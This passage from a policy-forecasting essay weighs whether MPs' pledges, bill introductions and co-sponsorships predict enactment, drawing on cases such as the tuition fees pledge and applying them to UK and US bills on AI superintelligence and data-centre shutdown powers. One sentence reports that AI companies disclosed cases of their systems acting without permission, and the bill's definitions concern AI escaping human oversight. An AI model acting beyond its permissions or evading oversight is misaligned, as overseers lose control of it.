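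MPs never resumed the debate on the Climate and Nature Bill. The Commons relisted it for July 2025, but too far down the day's business for MPs to reach it. An early day motion in May 2025, noting that the debate was unfinished, gained 106 signatures (UK Parliament, *Climate and Nature Bill*, 2025) but had no visible effect. Westminster Brief's *Climate and Nature Bill* dates the bill's last activity to the day of the adjournment, and the bill lapsed at the end of the session.

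In May 2026, Zero Hour (2026) announced that it would pursue the bill's contents by other routes because reintroducing the same bill would not produce a different outcome. It claims several concessions, including a new annual statement to Parliament on climate and nature, which may be worth having but is not the law that 246 parliamentarians had supported.

### The People's Pledge and the EU referendum

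The People's Pledge began in March 2011 as a campaign for a referendum on whether Britain should stay in the European Union. It signed up 87 MPs, or 13% of the Commons, in about a year. In December 2015 Parliament passed a law for a referendum, which took place the following June. The campaign got its law with less than half of Zero Hour's support among MPs.

Other pressures also favored a referendum. According to lgonza and the co-author, 61% of the public already supported one before the campaign launched. In October 2011 the Commons rejected a motion for a referendum by 483 votes to 111 (UK Parliament, *EU referendum debate*, 2011), but 81 Conservatives backed it against their own leadership (BBC, *In full*). In the next few years the UK Independence Party, which wanted to leave the EU, became a serious threat to Conservative seats. In January 2013 Cameron, by then prime minister, promised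 a referendum.

Ganderson's *Braking and exiting* (2024) traces the pressure back further, using 263 interventions by MPs in Commons debates between 2000 and 2015. Whenever a new European treaty came up, backbenchers demanded a say for voters, and party leaders placated them by promising a public vote on some issue. Each promise gave the backbenchers a stronger argument the next time. Brusenbauch Meislová's *„Issue capture“ a požadavek na uspořádání britského referenda v kontextu euroskeptické mobilizace* (2018) reports that scholars roughly agree that pressure from the Conservatives' hard Eurosceptic wing was the main cause of the referendum.

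The 87 signatures were largely a result of that pressure. The campaign's supporters credit it with a key role, and it may have helped by organising and quantifying the discontent. But someone who already knew that 81 Conservatives had defied their leader would have learned little more from the list.

A week after the 2015 election, the People's Pledge counted 370 MPs in favour of a referendum, 330 of them Conservatives (Graham, 2015, *General Election 2015 Live Blog*, Channel 4 News). That was a majority of the Commons, and a law followed within months. The count reached a majority because the Conservatives had already promised a referendum in their manifesto and won the election.

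### The tuition fees pledge

Before the May 2010 general election, the National Union of Students asked candidates to sign a very clear pledge to vote against any increase in university tuition fees in the next parliament. More than 1,000 signed, including all 57 Liberal Democrats who won seats. The Liberal Democrats then entered a coalition with the Conservatives, and in December the government asked the Commons to raise the maximum fee in England to £9,000 a year.

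Of the 57 Liberal Democrats, 28 voted for the increase, 21 (37%) voted against it as they had promised, and eight abstained or did not vote, according to The Independent's *Victory*. The government's majority was 21, so the measure would have failed if 11 of the Liberal Democrats who voted for it had voted against it.

Holding ministerial office made the biggest difference to whether Liberal Democrat MPs kept their pledge. The coalition agreement allowed them to abstain, but all 17 of the party's ministers backed the increase, Times Higher Education reported. Allowing for Chris Huhne, a minister who was abroad on the day, about 12 of the party's 40 MPs without ministerial posts voted for the increase. Another 21 of the 40, just over half, kept the pledge by voting against the increase, including Mike Crockart, who resigned as an unpaid ministerial aide to do so.

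Local voters seem to have mattered too. The Independent found that Nick Clegg, the party leader, was the only Liberal Democrat representing a university seat who voted for the increase. Breaking the promise also hurt the party later. It fell from 57 seats to eight at the 2015 election, although five years in coalition had given voters other reasons to leave it.

New Statesman (2010) identified three Conservative MPs who had signed the pledge, and none of them kept it. Six other Conservatives voted against the increase without having signed. In this small group, signing did not help predict who would rebel.

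### The nuclear weapons ban treaty in Australia

Countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations in 2017. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) asks members of parliament to pledge to work for their country to sign and ratify it. By the end of 2025, according to ICAN's *Annual Report 2025*, 2,189 members in 27 countries had made the pledge.

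Australia is the strongest counterexample to the idea that signatures predict policy, because it has not joined the nuclear ban treaty. ICAN Australia lists 115 current members of the federal parliament, or 51% of its 226 seats, as signatories to its pledge. One of them is Anthony Albanese, who signed in August 2017 while in opposition. In December 2018, he persuaded the Labor Party's national conference to promise that a Labor government would join the treaty, and in May 2022 he became prime minister.

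Australia has still not signed the nuclear ban treaty. Its government now abstains on the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, which it used to vote against, and sends observers to the treaty's meetings. Kawasaki (2026), in *オーストラリアは下院副議長がオブザーバー参加*, reported on 27 November that the latest observer was to be the deputy speaker of the lower house, Australia's most senior representative so far. Kawasaki partly attributes Australia's decision to stay out to its military alliance with the United States, whose nuclear weapons protect it. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia could be dangerously exposed if we sign the nuclear ban treaty* argues against joining in its title, and notes that 78% of Labor's federal parliamentarians had signed the pledge.

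Labor's promise was also conditional, which made it easier to postpone. ICAN Australia's *Labor Policy and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reproduces the text, which the party reaffirmed in July 2026. Labor will sign after "taking into account" the need for effective verification, compatibility with an older treaty, and work towards universal support. No nuclear-armed state has joined the prohibition treaty, so a government that wants to wait can always say that these conditions need more work.

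Countries where parliamentarians sign pledges may even be less likely to join the treaty. The 57 parliamentarians who signed in 2025 came from nine countries, and only Austria among them belongs to the treaty. Ghana, which ratified it that year, and Kyrgyzstan, which signed it, were not among the nine. The obvious explanation is that ICAN collects pledges where governments are resisting. Campaigners everywhere do this, so a long list of names can be a sign that a government is hard to persuade.

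### Promises by parties

Political scientists have much better data on party manifestos than on pledges signed by individual lawmakers, though a manifesto commits a whole party, which may go on to control the legislature's timetable. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 20,000 promises from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Many of the parties that entered government were highly likely to keep their promises, and significantly more likely than parties that stayed out.

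Sharing power made the most difference to whether governing parties kept their promises. Parties that governed alone kept the most, with or without a legislative majority. Within coalitions, a promise was more likely to be kept if the party that made it supplied the prime minister, or if a partner had promised something similar. The Liberal Democrats had neither advantage on tuition fees. The Conservatives were governing alone with a majority when they legislated for the referendum in 2015.

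Australian Labor also governs alone, but it hasn't kept its promise on the treaty after more than four years. One case doesn't contradict an average, but it shows that the average can be a poor guide to a particular promise. Thomson and colleagues counted only promises specific enough for a researcher to check, and manifestos include many routine ones that a government would have carried out anyway. A promise that would upset a major ally or a powerful industry probably has worse odds than the average. That caution applies to Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI models, even though Labour governs alone with a large majority.

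### What separates the cases

| Case | Lawmakers who signed | Share of chamber | Result | Time elapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 64% | Climate Change Act, without binding annual targets | 3.5 years from launch |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs, plus 54 peers | 30% of the Commons | Bill lapsed | More than 6 years from launch |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 13% | Referendum law | Nearly 5 years from launch |
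| Tuition fees | 57 Liberal Democrat MPs, plus some from other parties | 9% (Liberal Democrats only) | Fees rose; 21 of the 57 voted against | 7 months from the election |
| Nuclear ban treaty, Australia | 115 members of both houses | 51% | Not signed | More than 9 years from Albanese's signature |

The share of the chamber that signed poorly predicted these results. The second-largest share was for a treaty that Australia has not signed, while a campaign with one of the smallest shares got its law. A majority ought to matter more where lawmakers can force a vote, but in both countries the government largely decides what parliament votes on, and ministers decide whether to sign a treaty.

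Signatories may also fail to deliver after they gain power. Albanese signed before becoming prime minister, as did 17 Liberal Democrats who became ministers. Once in office, they had allies or coalition partners to satisfy, and the pledge was only one of several commitments. Signatures that candidates give in opposition should therefore count for less once those candidates are in government, when keeping the promise starts to have political drawbacks.

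Specific wording made broken promises easier to spot but did little to prevent them. The tuition fees pledge was the most specific of the five, and most of the Liberal Democrat MPs who had signed it failed to keep it. The consequences MPs faced on the day of the vote seem to have mattered more. A minister who kept the pledge would probably have had to resign, while an MP in a university seat who broke it had to face angry students. The early day motion and Zero Hour's list carried no comparable penalty for doing nothing.

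Competition between party leaders fits the results best. Labour ministers gave in on the climate bill when both other main parties had endorsed it, and Cameron promised a referendum while losing voters to a rival party that wanted to leave the EU. Zero Hour had no such help because, as Warren complains in *Government tries to bury the Bill… But we're bringing it back*, the Conservatives and Reform UK were abandoning the net zero emissions target by 2025. Labour therefore had less to fear from parties that might promise more on climate. In Australia, none of the 115 current signatories belongs to the main opposition parties, the Liberals and the Nationals. If this pattern holds, an endorsement from the leader of a large party would be better news for ControlAI's campaign than a doubling of its current tally, which covers about 7% of the Commons.

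This pattern deserves only modest confidence, because anyone could find one like it in five cases whose outcomes they already knew. The cases also can't supply a base rate. Four of the campaigns wanted a government to do something, and two succeeded. These four are far from a random sample, since people remember the Big Ask for its success and the tuition fees pledge for its spectacular failure. Even if they were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 7% to 93%.

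Early day motions would allow a better test, because Parliament keeps a public record of each motion and how many MPs signed it. A researcher could take every motion since, say, 1990 that asked for a new law and gained more than 100 signatures, and check how many of those laws Parliament passed within five years. Motions with fewer signatures would be the comparison group. The result would apply only to one country and to a kind of signature that is easy for MPs to give, but it would include forgotten campaigns that failed.

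## Bill introductions and amendments

Introducing a bill is a bigger step for a lawmaker than signing a statement, because a bill contains a specific proposal that its sponsor usually has to defend. But legislators introduce far more bills than they pass. How well an introduction predicts enactment depends on how hard it was to get and who controls the next stage.

### What it takes to introduce a bill

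The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) describes three ways for backbenchers in the House of Commons to introduce a bill. The best is to win a place in a ballot at the start of each session. The 20 winners get priority on the first seven of the 13 Fridays that the Commons sets aside for private members' bills. Another is to present a bill after giving notice, without a speech or a debate.

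The ten minute rule is the third route. It lets an MP speak just after Question Time on a Tuesday or Wednesday, a far better slot than a Friday. Only one MP a day can use it, and the party whips share out the slots by number of seats. An opponent can speak for ten minutes in reply, but MPs vote only if someone objects. The bill needs only a title and a short description at this stage, and its sponsor can leave the full text until the second reading.

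Introducing a bill in Congress is easier still. Members can introduce as many bills as they like, and each bill remains pending until the two-year Congress ends. Most states have similar rules, but some limit the number of introductions. Colorado normally allows each legislator five bills a year, so sponsoring an AI bill there uses one of the five. An introduction in Colorado is therefore stronger evidence that the sponsor cares about the subject than an introduction in Congress.

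Many sponsors know that their bill will fail, though they may be entirely sincere about AI. The Hansard Society describes ten minute rule bills as policy aims that MPs put into legislative language to get a speaking slot, and as a way to test opinion in the House. Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome, argued that a ban on superintelligence would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". In Congress, a member may also want a text ready in case it can be added to a larger bill.

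The absence of a bill is a more useful indicator than its introduction. Nearly every law starts as a bill, but many failed campaigns also get one introduced. If 80% of losing campaigns had found a sponsor, the likelihood ratio for an introduction would be 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25, which would barely change a forecast. A campaign with no bill, however, is unlikely to get its law this year. That inference is weaker in Britain, where ministers can introduce a government bill on a subject that no backbencher has raised.

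### British base rates

MPs and peers introduced 2,516 private members' bills between 2010 and 2024, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. Of these, 110 (4.4%) became law. Of the 698 bills that had a second reading debate scheduled, 16% became law. More than half of the bills that passed their second reading and secured a date for committee became law.

Most bills fail because they run out of time. Only the first bill on a Friday's list is certain to get a debate, and because speeches have no time limit, one or two opponents can keep talking until the main business ends at 2.30pm. Supporters can force a decision with a closure motion, but they need 100 MPs to vote for it on a day when most are in their constituencies. After 2.30pm, a clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and a single shout of "Object" is enough to stop any of them. Westminster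 Brief's *Business without Debate* records one such Friday in 2025, when MPs objected to bill after bill and sponsors had to name a later date, which for the Climate and Nature Bill was 29 May 2026.

The closure rule is one of the few points where the size of a British campaign's supporter list could directly affect a bill. ControlAI's list named 44 MPs in May 2026. If all 44 had attended on a Friday, they would still have needed 56 more MPs to force a vote. Even 100 supporters would help only a bill near the top of the day's list of bills, because the Speaker won't allow a closure motion until MPs have debated the bill for long enough.

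Ministers have further ways to stop a bill that passes its second reading. If the bill involves new public spending, only the government can move the money resolution that lets a committee consider its clauses. Bills also wait for a committee, because only one at a time considers private members' bills unless ministers agree to another. The second House is a minor obstacle by comparison, and 15 bills fell there between 2010 and 2024 after securing a second reading.

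Most bills fail without a vote, so their failure is weak evidence of how many MPs supported them. In the parliament that ended in 2024, MPs voted on the second reading of only one private member's bill, which concerned hunting trophies.

Success rates also differ greatly between the types of bill included in the 4.4% average. About three quarters of the 110 successes came from the ballot, and only five were ten minute rule bills. The Institute for Government does not give the number introduced for each type, but the rules allow a rough estimate for ten minute rule bills. The Commons sits for about 34 weeks a year, which gives 68 Tuesday and Wednesday slots, or about 950 over 14 years. MPs can't use the ten minute rule in roughly the first five weeks of a session, which removes about 120 slots over 12 sessions and leaves at most about 830.

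| Type of bill, 2010–24 | Introduced | Enacted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All private members' bills | 2,516 | 110 | 4.4% |
| Ballot bills | 220–240 (estimate) | About 82 | About 35% |
| All others | About 2,290 (estimate) | About 28 | About 1.2% |
| Ten minute rule bills | Up to about 830 (estimate) | 5 | About 0.6%, or more if slots went unused |

If MPs left a third of the slots unused, the rate for ten minute rule bills would be about 0.9%. Five successes are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. But a ballot bill was probably at least 30 times as likely to become law as a ten minute rule bill. A campaign that reports "a bill introduced in Parliament" should therefore state which type.

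Part of the ballot's advantage comes from handout bills, which government departments draft and give to backbenchers who have won a place. Ministers have already agreed to these bills, so they raise the average success rate of ballot bills above what an outside campaign should expect. A few MPs, meanwhile, introduce many bills each. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 28 bills for Friday 13 November, 13 of them from the Conservative MP Sir Christopher Chope. MPs also introduced 1.7 private members' bills per sitting day in 2023–24, up from 0.6 in 1997–98, so a new bill is weaker evidence of unusual interest than it used to be.

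A few private members' bills have made major changes to the law, including the 1960s bills that legalised abortion, decriminalised homosexuality in England and Wales, and suspended the death penalty in Great Britain. Parliament passed 172 private members' bills in that decade, compared with 110 in the 14 years to 2024. Most that pass now deal with narrow or technical matters.

The clearest recent exceptions are two Acts of 2019 that aimed to prevent Britain from leaving the European Union without a deal. MPs passed both against the government's wishes, after voting to take over parliamentary time that ministers normally control. To do this, they needed a majority of those voting in the Commons, on the dominant issue of the day, and a government too weak to stop them. A campaign with 44 named MPs is far from meeting those conditions.

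### The Artificial Superintelligence Bill

Few ten minute rule bills become law, and the government opposed Sobel's from the first day. On 8 September, Figueiredo (2026) reported in the MLex article *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support a ban but were "exploring" narrower measures on risks to national security. A bill's introduction can prompt ministers to take a public position, and for a forecaster, their opposition here was more important than the introduction itself.

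ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally works to develop such a system, or recklessly risks doing so, would commit an offence. Individuals could face life imprisonment, and companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court would normally order the model destroyed.

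The draft also covers steps towards superintelligence, which it calls precursors. Ministers would have to monitor large suppliers of computing power and make developers take precautions against improving four kinds of skill in their systems, such as launching cyberattacks or manipulating people without human direction. The draft bans one precursor, automated AI research, outright. It defines this as AI systems doing a substantial part of the work of designing and training other AI systems without a person approving each main stage. Automated AI research carries the same maximum penalties as building superintelligence, and it is no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or followed a voluntary safety code.

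The ban on automated research makes support for the bill harder to interpret, because leading AI companies openly pursue such research. An MP might want to prohibit superintelligence but hesitate to threaten researchers with life imprisonment for automating their own work. Out-Law reported that Sobel presented the bill in the Commons as a matter of sovereignty and compared superintelligence to a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres". MPs who agreed with the speech may not have studied the clauses. A committee would examine them, but only if the bill passed its second reading. The monitoring duties would probably also require public money, and therefore the government's consent.

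Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but MPs almost certainly never reached it. UK Parliament's list, as it stood in late October, put the bill twelfth, with five of Chope's bills above it. MPs would normally have dealt with those five before reaching Sobel's bill, but all five appeared again in UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) for 4 December, still waiting for their second reading. Davies also called Ben Lake's debate on 19 November the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which it could not have been if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier.

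The bill could have passed without debate after 2.30pm only if nobody objected, and government whips often object to bills that ministers oppose. It was not among the 28 bills on the list for 4 December. Sobel may have chosen a later Friday, but a new date does little to improve the bill's chances. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks legislation, any private member's bill in the Commons is unlikely to progress without a high place on the list or unanimous consent.

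The base rate for bills with a scheduled debate could greatly overstate the chances of Sobel's bill, which had a date for its second reading. Between 2010 and 2024, 16% of such bills became law, but they included ballot bills at the top of the list that ministers supported. A bill in twelfth place that the government opposes has a much lower chance, probably well below the 0.6% for ten minute rule bills in general, since the five of those that succeeded presumably had at least the government's consent. This forecast covers one bill in one session, not the chance that Britain eventually bans superintelligence by some other route.

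### The amendment on emergency shutdown powers

A campaign can avoid the queue for Friday debates by amending a government bill, which already has time in the Commons and will usually pass. On 18 March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let the secretary of state order data centres to shut down as a last resort. Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input, according to lgonza and a co-author.

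This is much milder than a ban. Companies could keep building more powerful systems, and ministers would only gain a power they might never use. ControlAI also emphasises that the clause would define superintelligence and might be the first law to do so. The clause's definition refers to systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". ControlAI's draft bill uses a narrower test, based on whether a system can defeat particular state authorities. Backing the amendment in March therefore did not mean endorsing the bill's ban or its definition.

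It is unclear whether the Commons ever voted on NC12. Proposing an amendment is easy, and MPs can withdraw one after a minister replies or leave it without a decision. A government with a majority can normally defeat any amendment it dislikes, so the near-certain passage of a government bill is no guide to the prospects of a backbencher's amendment to it. An amendment is a much stronger sign of enacted policy when ministers accept it, offer their own version or promise to return to the subject. A claim such as "More than ten MPs backed our amendment" doesn't show whether any of these happened.

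The same idea has reached Congress. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that members of both parties had just introduced an AI Kill Switch Act.

### AI bills in Congress and the states

Few bills of any kind get through Congress. In 2023 and 2024, members introduced about 16,000 bills, and 274 became law, or roughly 1.7%. This rate somewhat understates how many proposals succeed, because Congress often copies the text of small bills into large ones, such as the annual defence bill. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, counted more than 150 AI bills in that Congress and found that none had passed as a separate law.

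The next Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images without the consent of the people shown, including images made with AI. Most lists of AI legislation would include it, but it does not address catastrophic risk.

States pass AI bills more readily than Congress does. Legislators across all 50 states introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. By July, 38 states had adopted or enacted about 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. This suggests a success rate of around 10%, but the figure is rough because some of the measures may have been resolutions without legal force and some legislatures had not finished their sessions.

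Few of these state bills resemble what AI safety groups want. Most deal with deepfakes, chatbots, hiring, the government's own use of AI or similar subjects. Later in 2025, California and New York enacted laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A forecaster can't apply the 10% rate to bills of that kind, because it comes almost entirely from bills on other subjects. Two enactments would be a rate of 20% if legislators had introduced ten such bills, but 5% if they had introduced 40. To find the right rate, a forecaster has to read the bills to see what they require and which harms they address.

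A bill's title often doesn't show whether the bill addresses catastrophic risk. Representative Brad Sherman's bill sounds like a routine request for a study, but the Office of Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* explains that it concerns the possibility of AI becoming a "creature" with its own objectives. It therefore counts as a catastrophic-risk bill, as does the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced five days before Sobel's speech. In the states, Illinois's SB 315 qualifies because its audit and reporting rules cover catastrophic risks, while a bill on "AI safety" that only restricts chatbots for children does not.

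Even a carefully sorted count can include the same proposal more than once. In Congress, supporters often introduce identical bills in the House and the Senate, so a proposal with only one real chance of being enacted counts as two bills. Legislators also reintroduce unsuccessful bills. Lord Holmes first introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records another first reading on 4 March 2025. Anyone estimating a success rate should count proposals rather than bill numbers and decide beforehand whether a second attempt is a new case.

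### When a failed bill still moves a government

Campaigners reply that enactment is too narrow a test, because a failed bill can persuade the government to act. Their best British example concerns upskirting, which means photographing someone under their clothes without consent. In June 2018, the MP Christopher Chope blocked a private member's bill to make it a specific crime. The bill had come up after the main business ended, when a single objection could stop it. The government then introduced its own bill, which became law in February 2019. That month Chope also blocked a bill on female genital mutilation, and ministers again took over the proposal so that it could pass quickly.

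Statistics on private members' bills therefore miss some of their influence. If one in 20 of the 2,406 bills that failed between 2010 and 2024 had led the government to pass a similar law, there would be another 120 successes, and the overall rate would rise from 4.4% to about 9%. Nobody seems to have measured the actual share. Researchers could estimate it by taking a random sample of failed bills and checking whether a government bill with similar content followed within, say, three years, though this would be laborious.

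The upskirting case is a poor match for superintelligence, though, because ministers already supported the upskirting bill. A lone backbencher blocked it, and the public anger that followed gave the government a reason to hurry. The main obstacle to Sobel's bill is the government itself, rather than any single MP's objection.

A better comparison would be a bill that ministers first rejected and later adopted, such as the climate law that Friends of the Earth wanted, which ministers accepted after the leader of the opposition endorsed the idea. The Institute for Government notes that backbenchers often use their bills to argue for change in the hope of influencing government policy, but this doesn't establish how often they succeed.

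Sobel's bill could still contribute to a narrower law. On the day Sobel introduced it, Figueiredo reported that ministers were considering targeted measures. This timing is weak evidence of influence, because the government had probably started developing the idea before then. AI companies had also disclosed several cases of their systems acting without permission that year, which could have prompted both the bill and the ministers' interest. Stronger evidence would be a government bill that borrowed the draft's definition of superintelligence or its rules on computing power, or a minister who cited Sobel's bill as a reason to act.

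## Co-sponsorship

After introducing a bill, a sponsor usually tries to recruit co-sponsors. Co-sponsors back a specific text, so co-sponsorship is better evidence of support than a signature on a general statement like ControlAI's. But members co-sponsor far more bills than Congress passes, so a forecaster needs to know which co-sponsors make a bill more likely to pass, and by how much.

### What a name costs

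A bill has one sponsor and can have any number of co-sponsors. Members can join when the sponsor introduces the bill or months later, and they can withdraw. Members can co-sponsor only bills in their own chamber, so a proposal with supporters in both chambers usually needs two matching bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of Senate Bills* explains that supporters seek co-sponsors to show how much backing a bill has, often by sending other offices a "Dear Colleague" letter.

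Co-sponsoring a bill takes little effort. Sotoudeh, Porter and Krishnagopal (2024), in *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing*, report that between 2009 and 2019 the average representative co-sponsored 206 to 251 bills per two-year Congress, or about two a week. The average House bill had around 21 co-sponsors. Giommoni, Morelli and Paserman (2022), in *Signalling Incentives and the Quality of Legislation*, quote Senator Everett Dirksen, who tried to end the practice in the Senate in 1967. Dirksen described being asked to co-sponsor a long bill without knowing what was in it, and replying "All right, go ahead and add my name" so as not to offend a colleague.

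*The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022) cites earlier research showing that members rarely vote against a bill they have co-sponsored. Co-sponsorship is therefore a good predictor of how a member would vote, but a much weaker predictor of whether the bill will become law, because most bills never get a vote.

### Signals to voters or to colleagues

Political scientists have two main explanations for why members co-sponsor bills. One is position-taking, in which a member signs to show voters and interest groups where they stand, and benefits even if the bill fails. The other, which Daniel Kessler and Keith Krehbiel tested in 1996, is that members sign to inform each other. Most members don't have time to study most bills, so they can take co-sponsors from both parties as a sign that a bill is sound.

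According to Giommoni and colleagues, Kessler and Krehbiel found more evidence of signalling to colleagues than to people outside Congress. But Sotoudeh and colleagues note that co-sponsorship rises sharply in election years, which fits the position-taking account. Co-sponsorship can serve both purposes. The intended audience matters for forecasting because co-sponsorship aimed at voters may show only that an idea is popular. If colleagues learn from the names, the list may itself help the bill by persuading a committee chair to spend time on it. An unexpected name should then count for more than a predictable one.

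Members also take cues from outside groups. *Cue-Taking in Congress*, by Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, studied 6,633 House bills from 1999 to 2010 that members had promoted in Dear Colleague letters. It measured how well connected each endorsing group was by which organisations had signed Supreme Court briefs together. With other factors at typical values, a bill endorsed only by unconnected groups had about 33 co-sponsors, while one endorsed by a group as well connected as Planned Parenthood had about 51. A bill would need 61 endorsements from groups of no more than average connectedness to reach the same number. A small, new AI safety group would probably attract few co-sponsors by endorsing a bill on its own.

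### How much the number matters

*Cue-Taking in Congress* also tests whether bills with more co-sponsors get further, though only as far as passage in the House, not enactment. They do, but the association is small. Each extra co-sponsor raised the odds of passing the House by about 0.4%, after allowing for features of the bill and its sponsor. Converting the published coefficients into odds makes it easier to compare the number of names with other features:

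| Feature of a House bill | Odds of passing the House multiplied by |
| --- | --- |
| 50 more co-sponsors | 1.2 |
| 10 more endorsing groups | 1.1 |
| Sponsor sits on a committee that receives the bill | 2.4 |
| Sponsor chairs a committee | 2.8 |
| Sponsor belongs to the majority party | 3.9 |

A typical bill with no endorsing groups had a 9% chance of passing the House. Another 50 co-sponsors would raise that to about 11%. By the same arithmetic, having a sponsor in the majority party helps a bill as much as adding roughly 340 of the House's 435 members as co-sponsors.

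Even this small association is disputed. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a 1997 study by Rick Wilson and Cheryl Young, which covered every bill in one Congress, found no relationship between the number of co-sponsors and passage. They suggest their own result differs because their study covers 12 years and only bills that members were actively promoting. If so, co-sponsors may matter somewhat when a sponsor is working to pass a bill, but not when the bill is mainly a statement.

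### Party mix

Harbridge-Yong and colleagues studied the party of co-sponsors on all public bills from 1973 to 2016. For each member in each Congress, they calculated the average share of the member's co-sponsors who came from the other party, and compared it with a score for how far the member's bills advanced. The average share was 29% in the House and 35% in the Senate. Because they compared each member with the same member in other Congresses, lasting differences in skill or personality can't explain the results.

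Members scored higher when more of their co-sponsors came from the other party. A 19-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a score about 8% higher in the House and 6% higher in the Senate. Scores were highest when co-sponsors were split about evenly between the parties.

Unlike most research on co-sponsorship, theirs also measures enactment. The same 19-point increase was associated with about 0.09 more laws per Congress for a representative and 0.11 for a senator, or roughly one extra law every 20 years. The Senate result would have narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance if the researchers had used a two-sided test. The number of co-sponsors was an even weaker predictor. For a representative, doubling the average from 22 to 44 was associated with about 0.02 more laws per Congress, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

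The value of support from the other party did not detectably shrink as Congress became more polarised, at least up to 2016. But some of that support may be reciprocal. When representatives increased the share of their co-sponsorships that went to the other party's bills by ten percentage points, the share of their own bills' co-sponsors who came from that party rose by about three points.

### Influential co-sponsors

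It is plausible that a senior co-sponsor, or one on the right committee, is worth several others, as campaigners often assume, but the evidence is mostly about sponsors. *Cue-Taking in Congress* found that the sponsor's committee seat mattered a great deal, while seniority made no detectable difference to passage after accounting for committee positions.

Sotoudeh and colleagues come closest to testing the influence of co-sponsors. They scored each representative on how often bills backed jointly by that representative and colleagues passed the House, giving more weight to recent bills. On average, the highest score among a bill's backers was about 25% higher for bills that passed than for bills that failed, and the average score was 14% higher. They conclude that one very influential co-sponsor is a better sign that a bill will pass than several moderately influential ones.

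That conclusion needs more caution than they give it. By their definition, a representative's score in a given month includes bills introduced that month which later passed. A successful bill therefore raises its backers' scores, so part of the gap in scores between passed and failed bills results from the definition itself. A bill with more cosponsors is also more likely to have at least one high scorer, so the measure partly reflects the number of cosponsors as well as their influence. They also did not control for committee assignments or the subject of the bill.

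They also measured House passage rather than enactment. In their data, 7% to 13% of House bills passed the House in each Congress, but only 3% to 4% became law. Most of the bills they counted as successes therefore failed later, although other bills may have carried some of their contents into law.

### Bills that were already popular

A bill with many co-sponsors may pass because its contents were popular from the start. Bills that award medals or name federal buildings, for example, pass the House more often than other bills, and Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues estimate that they attract about 78 co-sponsors, compared with 33 for the others. That does not mean a disputed AI bill could do as well by adding 45 co-sponsors. Committee chairs have less need to prove that they have support, and their bills have about 14% fewer co-sponsors than similar bills but nearly three times the odds of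 passing.

The content of more serious bills matters too. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz used co-sponsorships, votes and interest groups' positions to estimate how moderate 1,007 bills from 2007 to 2016 were. Moderate proposals advanced further than partisan ones. A sponsor who weakens a bill until both parties can accept it will therefore tend to gain both co-sponsors and a better chance of passage. Persuading more members to co-sponsor the original, stronger text might improve its chances much less.

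Timing can also produce a misleading correlation, because members join bills that are already advancing. Partly for this reason, Harbridge-Yong and colleagues used the other party's share of co-sponsors rather than a raw count. *Cue-Taking in Congress* counts everyone who co-sponsored a bill at any point during that Congress, including those who signed after a committee had approved it. A forecaster looking at a new bill doesn't have that total. Congress records when each co-sponsor joins, so researchers could instead count co-sponsors 60 days after introduction and check whether that number predicts which bills become law.

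A change in House rules may offer better evidence about whether co-sponsors help a bill become law. From 1969 until 1979, the House allowed no more than 25 names on a bill, while the Senate had no limit. Giommoni and colleagues compared bills from the two chambers before and after the House removed its cap, using about 103,000 bills from 1973 to 1989. Relative to Senate bills, House bills gained 6.6 co-sponsors on average, and their chance of becoming law rose by 1.9 percentage points. That is a large increase given that only 4.8% of all the bills became law.

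Giommoni and colleagues measured how the rule change affected enactment across the whole House, not how adding a name affects a particular bill, so their result doesn't show that seven more names raise a bill's chances by nearly two points. The number of House bills fell sharply after the change, apparently because members could now support a colleague's bill instead of writing their own. The number of laws that began in the House also fell relative to the Senate, but by less, so a larger share of House bills succeeded. Giommoni and colleagues think that committees had more time to improve each bill. The Senate is a less reliable comparison because it changed party control in 1981, soon after the reform.

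Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005), in *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, use co-sponsorship for a more modest purpose, measuring support for ideas that never reach a vote. They grouped identical or nearly identical bills, including bills from different Congresses, into single proposals and followed a random sample of 60 proposals until they became law or disappeared. Most were on the agenda only briefly. They recommend using trends in sponsorship as a measure of support, which later researchers could try to explain. This is an argument for the construct validity of co-sponsorship, but they don't estimate how well it predicts enactment.

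### When enough names can force a vote

House rules also attach consequences to the number of co-sponsors at two thresholds. One is 290, which is two-thirds of the House. Since 2019, if a bill keeps at least that many co-sponsors for 25 days on which the House sits, and its main committee still hasn't reported it, the sponsor can get it onto the Consensus Calendar. Leaders are supposed to bring up bills from this calendar regularly, but they choose which ones.

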